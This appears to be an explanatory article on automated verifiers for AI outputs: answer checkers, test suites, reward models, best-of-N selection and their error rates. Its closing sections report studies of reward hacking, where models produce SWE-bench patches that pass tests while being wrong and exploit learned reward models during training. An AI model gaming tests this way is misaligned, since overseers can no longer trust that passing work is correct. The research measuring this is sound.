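# Automated verifiers that decide which AI outputs are accepted

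## What an automated verifier does

An automated verifier is a program or model that checks an AI system's output and accepts, rejects or scores it. Some verifiers are a few lines of code that compare two numbers, while others are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that reason at length about an answer before judging it. Developers use verifiers because AI systems produce far more text, code and mathematics than people have time to check.

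Suppose a programmer needs a function that counts the days between two dates, and has a language model write ten versions. The programmer also has a test suite of twenty pairs of dates, each with the correct count. A script runs every version on every pair and accepts only the two versions that get all twenty right. The language model is the *generator*, the AI system whose outputs need checking. The script is the *verifier*, and the tests are the *reference*, the material the verifier checks outputs against. In other cases, the reference may be an answer key or the formal statement of a theorem.

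The two accepted programs may still be wrong. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year gets 1900 wrong, but it will pass if none of the twenty pairs spans February 1900. One of the eight rejected programs may count correctly but print "31 days" where the test has "31". The programmer wants correct counts for all dates, but the script checks only twenty pairs. This difference between what a verifier checks and what its users want is the *specification gap*.

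Many verifiers work without a reference answer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a response and returns 1 to accept the response or 0 to reject it. In the paper's experiments, the verifier is a language model that doesn't see the correct answer. An *LLM judge* is a language model that developers prompt or train to give such verdicts on another model's output, sometimes with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. A *reward model* instead gives a numerical score, and is trained on human preferences or on answers labeled correct or incorrect.

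Written rules take less compute to run than models, but they are brittle. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that fails to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes". It also distinguishes outcome verification, which checks only the final answer, from process verification, which checks the reasoning step by step.

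### Where a verdict decides something

Verifiers have four uses, and a mistake has different consequences in each. One use is choosing among candidates. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each problem, ranked them with a verifier and returned the top one. A verifier can only choose from what the generator has written, so success also depends on *coverage*, the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct.

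Verifiers also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and receives a reward for each, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave a model 10 points when a checking function found its answer correct and none otherwise, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems with an answer key, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that a small program could test. They named the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. A false acceptance is more serious in training because the model can learn to trigger it repeatedly. A false acceptance that can be learned in this way is an *exploitable error*.

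When a verifier grades a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, its mistakes change the published score but not the model. The grading rules still need care, because models do not all write their final answers in the same form. Lambert and colleagues tried three ways of extracting the final answer from responses to MATH, a collection of competition problems.

The remaining job is to allow or block what a deployed product does. A filter may block a chatbot's reply that contains instructions for making a weapon, or a coding agent's command that would delete files. Wrongly accepting an output can lead to immediate harm, and legitimate users are left without help when the filter wrongly rejects one.

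### The four outcomes of a check

For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, every check ends in one of four ways.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | True acceptance (rate τ) | False rejection (rate 1 − τ) |
| **Output is wrong** | False acceptance (rate f) | True rejection (rate 1 − f) |

The *true acceptance rate*, τ, is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the *false rejection rate*, 1 − τ, is the share of them that it rejects. The *false acceptance rate*, f, is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Research papers usually call f the false positive rate and 1 − τ the false negative rate.

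Users of a verifier mostly care about something else, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. This is the *precision of acceptance*. If the generator is right with probability p, then

precision = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f).

Take a verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones:

- Generator right 50% of the time: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%.
- Generator right 1% of the time: 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) ≈ 8%.

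In the second case, 10 of the 1,000 outputs are correct. The verifier accepts 9 of them, along with 99 of the 990 wrong ones. Restoring 90% precision with the same τ would require cutting f from 10% to about 0.1%. A verifier that works well on routine tasks can therefore be close to useless on tasks that the generator almost never solves, which are often the tasks where people most want one.

The calculation treats τ and f as constants, but both vary in real verifiers. Zhou and colleagues had fifteen language models, including GPT-4o, check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The models recognised correct answers less often on hard problems than on easy ones, so τ fell along with p. f rose with the strength of the generator, because stronger models made mistakes that were harder to spot. All fifteen models are now old, but if the pattern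 persists, an f measured on last year's generator will be too low for this year's stronger one.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. To check a completed sudoku grid, a person looks for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. To complete the grid, they have to try digits, run into contradictions and go back. Factorisation is similar. One multiplication confirms that 8051 is 83 × 97, but someone who starts from 8051 and tries the primes in order doesn't find a factor until the twenty-third. For the enormous numbers used in cryptography, finding the solution is practically impossible while checking one takes a split second, and the security of the internet depends on that difference, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out. Proofs can work this way too. A reader who checks a fully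 written-out proof has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, but doesn't have to come up with the idea behind the argument.

These cases all involve search. Anyone who has a verifier also has a generator of sorts, since they could propose candidates and test each one until something passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) therefore attributes the gap between producing and checking to the work the search takes. It is still unknown whether answers that are quick to check are always quick to find (the P versus NP problem).

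Language models have a similar gap with plain facts, like the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist. The models learned to tell the true statement from a false one before they could produce the answer, and later training on unrelated material damaged recall more than recognition. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same order on real stock prices and basketball scores. But after training on a changed version of an invented fact, the models produced the new answer while accepting both the new and the old one as correct, so a model like that would be a poor verifier of anything that had recently changed.

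People can also make checking easier by doing work beforehand. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of an answer key for a competition problem and a good test suite for a program. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, unless there is a key to compare the answer with. Somebody still has to prepare the key, and any mistake in it affects every verdict based on it.

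The advantage shrinks when an output is correct only if it contains no mistakes. Proving a program correct means covering every possible input, even though a single failing input is enough to prove it wrong. Essays are harder still to check, because each statement may need its own evidence, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

Research reports written by AI systems are an extreme case because they may contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to verify. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check such reports in their own fields, and hid among the claims some that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. The specialists classified 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained an error, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 80%. The researchers then had AI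 agents dispute the existing labels and supply evidence, and the specialists ruled on each dispute. After four rounds, accuracy was 90.9%. Judging a specific objection seems to be much easier than looking for a mistake that may not exist.

News is hard to verify in a different way, because experts disagree. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked claims in AI-written news reached an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level. An AI judge tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that in 60% of them, either the judge was right and the experts wrong, or the claim was ambiguous. One sentence, for instance, described "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme as expiring when some remained.

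*Rubric Curriculum RL* argues that checking should have an even larger advantage over writing in fiction and poetry, since a writer has to find something both good and new. Even if that is right, automated judges of creative writing have had uneven results, some of them close to guessing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, screened to remove factual and grammatical errors and large differences in length. The models had to pick the text that human annotators had rated higher, so guessing would score 50%. LLM judges averaged 53.9% and standard reward models 52.7%. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging reached 81.8% in English, but two others of the same type scored only 56.8% and 62.5%. Ordinary judges did better on pairs of Reddit stories in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025). The best of them agreed with human preferences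 73% of the time, and reward models trained on such pairs reached 78%.

These differences matter for what AI systems become good at. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable in this sense if people agree on what a good solution is, checks are fast, many checks can run at once, their results closely track quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. The essay's evidence is that most of the benchmarks AI has solved are easy to check. But, as the essay acknowledges, a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few cases that could count against the law. The idea is still plausible, and the history of verifiers fits it fairly well.

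### A short history

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed tasks for which nobody could write down a reward. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which they preferred, and trained a reward model on the answers. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which people can recognise far more easily than they can demonstrate. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues applied learned verifiers to school mathematics and found that adding one helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. Their verifier learned from final answers alone, so its training data counted flawed reasoning as correct whenever it led to the right number. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared that approach with feedback on each step and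 found little difference in final performance on school problems. The difference was clear on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps, and the resulting reward model picked correct solutions to 78.2% of a set of competition problems, more than a model trained on outcomes did. Human labels for every step are expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes. Some estimated the quality of a step from whether attempts that continued from it reached the right answer, and *LeanPRM* (2026) took its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. RLVR instead avoided using a learned verifier wherever an answer key or a test suite was enough. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a model trained with rewards only for correct final answers and proper formatting improved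 its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models in training exploit them, but it kept them for general helpfulness and safety, where it had no answer key. By late 2026 *Rubric Curriculum RL* and similar work were using rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without an answer key.

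## Choosing one answer from many candidates

A simple way to get a better answer from a generator is *best-of-N* selection. A developer has the generator write N candidates for the same task, runs the verifier on each and submits one. The system submits the highest-scoring candidate, or one of the accepted candidates if the verifier only accepts or rejects. The method is common in industry. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions its use in a "high compute" mode of Anthropic's Claude 4 and in DeepMind's AlphaCode, which filtered programs with test cases.

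Best-of-N fails if no candidate is correct, or if a correct candidate exists but the system submits an incorrect one. More sampling reduces only the first kind of failure.

### A random pick among accepted candidates

Suppose a verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, and the system submits a random accepted candidate, or nothing if there is none. Each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and an incorrect one with probability f. The probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is then a = τp, and the probability that it is accepted, whether or not it is correct, is s = a + f(1 − p).

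The verifier rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, which is the precision of acceptance, and a random pick among several accepted candidates doesn't change that. Multiplying the two gives

success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and a longer version for several generators. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the success rate approaches a/s but never exceeds it.

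If p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, then a = 0.18, s = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, and the ceiling is 0.18/0.26, or 69%. If p is 0.01 and τ and f stay the same, the ceiling is about 8%, the precision calculated in the previous section.

| Candidates | Coverage (p = 0.2) | Success (p = 0.2) | Coverage (p = 0.01) | Success (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 5% | 3.6% |
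| 10 | 89% | 66% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 18% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 63% | 8.3% |

With a single candidate, the verifier slightly lowers the chance of submitting a correct answer, because it sometimes rejects a correct candidate and there is no other to submit. On the hard task, a set of 100 candidates includes a correct answer 63% of the time, but the system submits a correct one only 8% of the time.

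False acceptances do more lasting damage than false rejections. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), sampling more candidates can raise accuracy to 100%, as long as the verifier accepts some correct ones (τ > 0). Rejecting nine in ten correct answers then only makes the search longer. If f is above zero, accuracy stays below 100% however many candidates are sampled.

The first accepted candidate is as likely to be correct as a random accepted one, so a system can stop as soon as the verifier accepts one. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems. Stopping early achieved about the same success rate with 5 to 25% less compute, and using the saved compute on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average.

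The table assumes that every task is equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which can make the success rate much lower than the table predicts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with numbers close to those in the example. A small model answered 512 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, 32 times each, and was right 20.9% of the time. Flipping 10% of a perfect verifier's verdicts makes τ 0.9 and f 0.1. For equally hard questions, the formula then gives a success rate of about 70%, but the measured rate was 53.1%. With 30% of verdicts flipped, it fell to 28.7%. The perfect verifier reached 77.2%, because the model never got the remaining questions right in 32 attempts. A verifier that checked only the answer's format scored 21.3%, about the same as picking at random.

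Differences in difficulty also make late acceptances less trustworthy. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.01, with the same verifier as before. If the verifier accepts the first candidate, that candidate is correct 51% of the time, but this falls to 27% if it rejects nine and accepts the tenth, because a long run of rejections suggests a hard task. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked solutions that a verifier had accepted and found more false ones among problems that had needed more attempts. LLM judges also rechecked the solutions, but underestimated the issue.

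### Can a weak model catch up by trying more often?

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) was the first paper to state the ceiling clearly. Repeated sampling had raised hopes that weak models could match strong ones if they made enough attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) gave those hopes some support. The share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts rose over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model went from solving 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

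Results like this can look better than they are if the same tests select and grade the program, because a wrong program that passes counts as a success. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with few tests per task, as the verifier. They counted a program as correct only if it passed extended versions with many more tests. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution also turned decimals into integers, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers.

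Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. A stronger model's wrong programs can still pass more often, but it writes fewer of them. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't catch up, however many programs it generates. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of several models compared with GPT-4o. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would have helped these models considerably.

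Submitting a wrong program can also be worse than submitting nothing, for example if it opens a security hole. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted 0 to 8 points for a wrong one, and gave 0 if no program passed. With a penalty of 4, submitting a program that passed raises the expected score only if its chance of being correct is above 80%. At that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At higher penalties, it was sometimes zero. Easy tasks took only a few attempts, so later attempts mostly went to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

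The best number of attempts was much higher for some models than for others, particularly at low penalties, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. They used only coding tasks, with tests written by people. All the models are now old, and current ones may well do better on these tasks. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any generator whose verifier accepts some wrong answers.

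### Picking the highest score

Picking the top-scoring candidate is often better than picking a random accepted one, because a score contains more information than an accept-or-reject verdict. But as the number of candidates, N, grows, the winning score tends to rise, and eventually only the precision among the very highest scores matters.

A hypothetical reward model gives every correct answer 8 out of 10 and most wrong answers 3, but one wrong answer in a hundred has some feature that earns it a 10. If a fifth of all candidates are correct, the top-scoring one among ten is correct 83% of the time. This falls to 45% among 100 candidates and about 2% among 500, because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong answer that scores 10, and a set of 500 almost certainly does. With 500 candidates, a random pick among those that score at least 8 would be correct 96% of the time.

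Dorner and colleagues worked out the general case using the verifier's *ROC curve*. A developer can turn scores into verdicts by setting a threshold, and each threshold has its own τ and f. The ROC curve plots τ against f, from the strictest threshold, where both are near zero, to the loosest, where both are 1. With very many candidates, only the slope at the strict end matters. If the slope is k, success approaches

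kp / (kp + 1 − p).

As the number of candidates grows, success for p = 0.2 approaches 69% with a slope of 9 and 93% with a slope of 50. It approaches 100% if some correct answers score higher than every wrong one. Adding candidates can lower success only if the curve isn't concave, meaning that answers in some higher range of scores are correct less often than answers in a lower range. The imaginary reward model has this defect at a score of 10.

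A small trial can therefore be a poor guide to a large run. The gain from a second candidate depends on the area under the whole curve, while the result with thousands of candidates depends on a tiny part of it. On GSM8K, Dorner and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter verifier and a 32-billion-parameter one did equally well at low budgets and differed only at higher ones. They also proved that, if the curve is concave, drawing candidates one at a time until a score passes a threshold does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates. The advantage disappears at very large budgets.

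In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use the reward model's average error over the generator's outputs to bound the loss from best-of-N. The bound has two parts. The first shrinks as N grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second grows with the square root of N, because larger samples contain more of the rare outputs that the reward model badly overrates. Errors on these outputs can be very large even when the average error is small. On GSM8K, accuracy rose with N and then fell, even though the selected answers' scores went up.

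Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, InferenceTimePessimism. It calculates a cutoff from the scores of a sample of candidates, then accepts a candidate with a probability proportional to how far its score is above the cutoff. This limits how much an inflated score can raise a rare answer's chance of being accepted. They prove that the rule's guaranteed performance doesn't fall as the number of candidates grows, although a developer still has to tune how cautious it is.

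Picking the highest-scoring candidate can work very well when there are few candidates and the verifier is good. *SWE-World* (2026) applied this method to a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With a verifier that predicted a detailed test report before scoring, choosing among eight attempts raised the share of issues solved from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two other verifiers reached only 59.4% and 59.6%. Gains with one levelled off at about five attempts, and results with the other fluctuated from three onwards.

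Best-of-N requires a verifier to rank answers to the same question, and a verifier can do this badly even if it looks accurate overall. For example, if it gives high scores to answers to easy questions and low scores to answers to hard ones, its scores will track correctness across a benchmark. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers, the best of which has a quality of 0.90. If a judge gives all four its top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. Judges that score on a coarse scale seem particularly prone to such ties.

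### Voting, and how to spend a budget

Many tasks have no answer key or test suite for choosing among candidates. A common substitute is majority voting, in which the system submits the most frequent final answer. *Large Language Monkeys* found that both majority voting and selection by reward models stopped improving after several hundred samples. Iyengar analyzed the paper's published samples for 128 MATH problems, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model found the right answer at least once on 98% of the problems, but voting accuracy stayed near 43% because some wrong answer was more common on most of them. Drawing more samples doesn't correct this, because the vote just settles more firmly on the answer the model gives most often.

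These samples come from old models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would do on MATH. The same gap can still appear on any problem that a model solves only occasionally.

Asking a model to choose among its own candidate answers can work worse than taking a majority vote. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that chose this way scored 8 to 17 points below a majority vote in all four settings. A bug initially hid this gap because the code scored the majority answer instead of the one the model picked.

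Developers with a fixed budget have to decide which models to use and how to divide the budget between sampling and checking. Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT to make these decisions. The developer first runs a pilot on tasks with known answers, typically with 32 samples per task, and records the verifier's verdicts. SPLIT uses the pilot to estimate how task difficulty varies, how often the verifier errs, and how often different generators fail on the same tasks. It then applies the success formula to each plan on a list and chooses the plan with the highest predicted success.

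To test it, Iyengar ran the pilot on half of a benchmark's tasks and applied the chosen plan to the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each approach fell short of the best plan in hindsight, averaged over budgets.

| Approach | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, simulated verifier | CodeContests, real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Always the strongest model | 12.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
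| Equal use of all models | 16.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Most accurate model for its cost | 19.8 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

The 12-point gap on MATH makes the strongest-model rule look worse than it is, because the rule submitted nothing when one sample from the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded the budget, as happened at the smallest budgets. A sensible developer would have switched to a model that fit the budget, as SPLIT did. With real tests on CodeContests, the difference between SPLIT and the strongest-model rule was not statistically significant.

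Iyengar's results on checking are more useful. For a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified that made only one attempt, rejecting patches that a language model scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier threw out correct patches and there was nothing to replace them. SPLIT used no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. Extra calls to LLM judges were worthwhile on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but not on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. The best selection method also differed between the two. Picking the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers gave 86 to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, less than a single judge call.

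Mixing two generators, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, added only 1.6 points on MATH because they tended to fail on the same problems. If their failures had been independent, the gain would have been about 5 points.

SPLIT needs tasks that have known answers and resemble the real work. It also needs a new pilot when the generator changes, because the verifier's error rates may change too. It is better at comparing plans than at forecasting. For top-score selection on SWE-bench Verified, extending the curve from the pilot gave more accurate forecasts than SPLIT did.

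### When a flawed verifier is good enough

How much a verifier's mistakes matter depends on how far a system relies on it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses this by limiting how far selection may change the generator's output. Selection makes some outputs more likely, and the limit, β, caps the average factor of increase across the outputs that the system submits. (The paper calls this a coverage constraint, which is different from coverage in the sense of getting at least one correct attempt.) β = 1 allows no change. Submitting only correct answers requires β to be at least 1/p, where p is the probability that a generated answer is correct, so β must be at least 5 when p is 0.2.

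For each β, a perfect verifier would achieve some best possible success rate, and a flawed verifier falls short of it by

loss = (best possible success − p)(1 − αJ).

Here J is τ − f, known as *Youden's index*, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses. The factor α depends on β, p and s. At β = 2, the best possible success rate is 60%, and the flawed verifier from the worked example reaches 49%. At β = 5, the best possible rate is 100%, and the flawed verifier reaches 69%, the ceiling given earlier. The loss grows with β at first, then may grow or shrink, depending partly on whether the verifier accepts more candidates than are correct, and finally levels off. Experiments with two Qwen3 models followed the predicted curves closely.

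One reply to worries about the ceiling is that most systems don't sample enough candidates to reach it. Iyengar proved that a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers lowers the success rate by at most N × f, compared with one that has the same τ but never accepts them. With ten candidates and an f of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point. With an f of 10%, the loss in the worked example is only 1.4 points for two candidates but about 20 points for ten.

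Another reply is that some verifiers are almost perfect. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their argument, since a proof that passes is correct. Learned verifiers can also be very accurate on narrow tasks. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, tested one on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. Korman trained a second model to reconstruct the generator's reasoning from the question and the answer. An answer scores high if the second model assigns high probability to the generator's actual reasoning given that answer. On puzzles for which the generator had produced both right and wrong answers, the highest-scoring answer was correct 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for majority voting. However, the generator had only 0.6 billion parameters, and a few lines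 of code can check a Countdown answer exactly. It is unclear whether the method would do as well on tasks without such a check.

Both replies are convincing for tasks that the generator solves fairly often, but weaker for hard tasks, which are the main reason to draw many candidates. A generator that is right once in a hundred attempts needs about 230 candidates to reach 90% coverage, so a small budget is not enough. A 90% ceiling would also require cutting f to about 0.1%, as in the earlier calculation of precision.

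## Answer checkers and test suites

Answer checkers and test suites are the two most common rule-based verifiers. Answer checkers compare a model's final answer with an answer key, while test suites run a program on chosen inputs. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Test suites both reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones, and even a program that passes a very good suite can be one that no software project's maintainers would want.

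### How an answer checker loses a correct answer

An answer checker usually works in three steps. *Extraction* finds the final answer in the response, for example by taking whatever the model put in a box at the end. *Normalisation* removes formatting differences that don't matter, such as spaces and dollar signs. The *equivalence test* then decides whether the result matches the reference answer.

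Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and a model's response ends with "The probability is 0.5." An equivalence test that compares characters rejects this answer because "0.5" and "1/2" are different strings, but one that converts both to numbers accepts it. Conversion doesn't help if the checker has already extracted the wrong text. If it extracts the last number in the response, it would take the 2 from "The probability is 1/2" and reject that answer too.

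More elaborate checkers use computer algebra, so they can verify that (a + 5)(b + 2) equals ab + 2a + 5b + 10. But some answers can't be judged without the question. If the key has 1/3, then 12/36 is acceptable unless the question asked for the simplest form. An angle of 0.5π is the same as 90°, but a checker given only the two answers cannot determine that they are angles. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a figure from Lambert and colleagues that the extraction rule alone can change scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

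*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) examines which correct answers checkers reject. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. A checker that rejects such a rewrite is certainly wrong, so nobody has to judge the cases by hand. Xin tested four checker configurations, including two settings of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library, and scored each one only on the forms it is supposed to handle.

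| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison in the style of DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| String, then numerical, then algebraic comparison | 87.3% | No verdict on the other 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

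Most of these failures have little to do with mathematics. The default setting of Math-Verify accepted 1/2 written in LaTeX, a common notation for typesetting mathematics, but rejected the same answer when it ended with a full stop. The string comparison also rejected a quarter of the answers rewritten from fractions to decimals or from decimals to fractions. The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of all rewrites, although some of these were in forms that the plain-expression setting doesn't claim to handle. The results in two papers that name the same library may therefore come from quite different verifiers.

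Checkers also need some tolerance to accept 0.333 for 1/3, and this can let wrong answers through. The three-stage checker accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. With a reference of 1,000,000, it would accept an answer that was off by 100. All these answers are wrong if the question asks for an exact count, such as the number of ways to arrange something.

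Xin's percentages don't show how many of a real model's correct answers a checker would reject, because models don't write all these forms equally often. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives figures for real outputs in mathematics, taken from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three popular checkers on answers to problems from four training datasets and found a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall (the true acceptance rate, τ) of 0.86 to 0.93. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and it agreed closely with people on a sample of 1,000. With a recall of 0.86, a model that gets 80% of a benchmark right would score about 69%.

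The losses are greatest on hard problems. Recall fell to 0.78 on a more challenging dataset and below 0.6 on general science questions. It was also lower for stronger models, so a checker like this will tend to understate progress. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower recall to complex problems that only stronger models can solve and that the rules then grade incorrectly.

The precision would be much lower on problems that the generator rarely solves. If half of the tested answers were correct, the same error rates would give a precision of only about 50% on problems that the generator solves once in a hundred attempts.

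Other studies report figures that look far worse, partly because they measure different things. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% turned out to be correct. This is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the share of correct answers that were rejected. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested a checker based on Math-Verify on a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The checker agreed with only 22.2% of these judgments, and did worst when the answers were lists or text. Gemini may have been too lenient, but a model trained to check answers agreed with it 78.7% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably came from the checker's rules.

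Some wrong verdicts come from mistakes in the reference answers. Zhu and Kang, whom Gupta and Joshi cite, found labelling errors in 62% of a sample of tasks where a model must turn a question into a database query.

### What passing the tests shows

A test suite can accept programs that look nothing like the original solution, because it checks only their results. But as in the date-counting example, passing shows only that a program works on the tested cases. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, which is too many to test, so showing that it works on all of them takes a formal proof.

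In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. Measured scores fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey, and 11% of the benchmark's own reference solutions turned out to be faulty. However, added tests can also reject correct programs. Zhang (2026), whom the survey also cites, looked at programs that passed the original MBPP tests but failed an extended set, and found that only about half were wrong.

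SWE-bench, the benchmark used for the earlier results on software issues, takes its tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or feature request that a developer has already resolved. An AI agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to that code. The patch passes if the tests for the issue now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of 93 software developers, who screened out tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. According to the research group Epoch AI, most of the 500 tasks would take a human engineer less than an hour.

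Developers write tests to check their own fix, and these tests can miss errors in other fixes. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test only covered rows missing both x and y. One agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately. It passed the test, but when a row was missing only x, the columns ended up with different lengths and the function raised an error.

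*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. If an agent's patch and the original human fix gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers decided whether the old tests had been inadequate. The team found 36 tasks with too few tests. They also found faults in the code that reads the test results. For example, it could get a test's name wrong when the test's log entry ran over two lines.

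Yu and colleagues identified 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had marked as passing. Correcting the code that reads the results alone exposed 143 wrong patches. The corrections changed the rank of 24% of entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 41% on the Lite leaderboard. On Verified, the second-place agent moved into a tie for first.

### How often a wrong patch can pass

Yu and colleagues examined patches that agents had written to try to solve the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, instead had a model try to write wrong patches that would pass. The first version of the paper reported that Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (28.5%), and Gupta and Joshi's survey repeats that figure. Rajan has since corrected it to 22.4%, because on three of the 14 tasks the patch that passed was the real fix.

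The figure also depends on what counts as a wrong patch and on how capable the attacking model is.

| Attacking model | What counts | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Every passing patch, as first published | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Patches that behave differently from the human fix | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Patches that a reader judged to be hacks | 16.3% |
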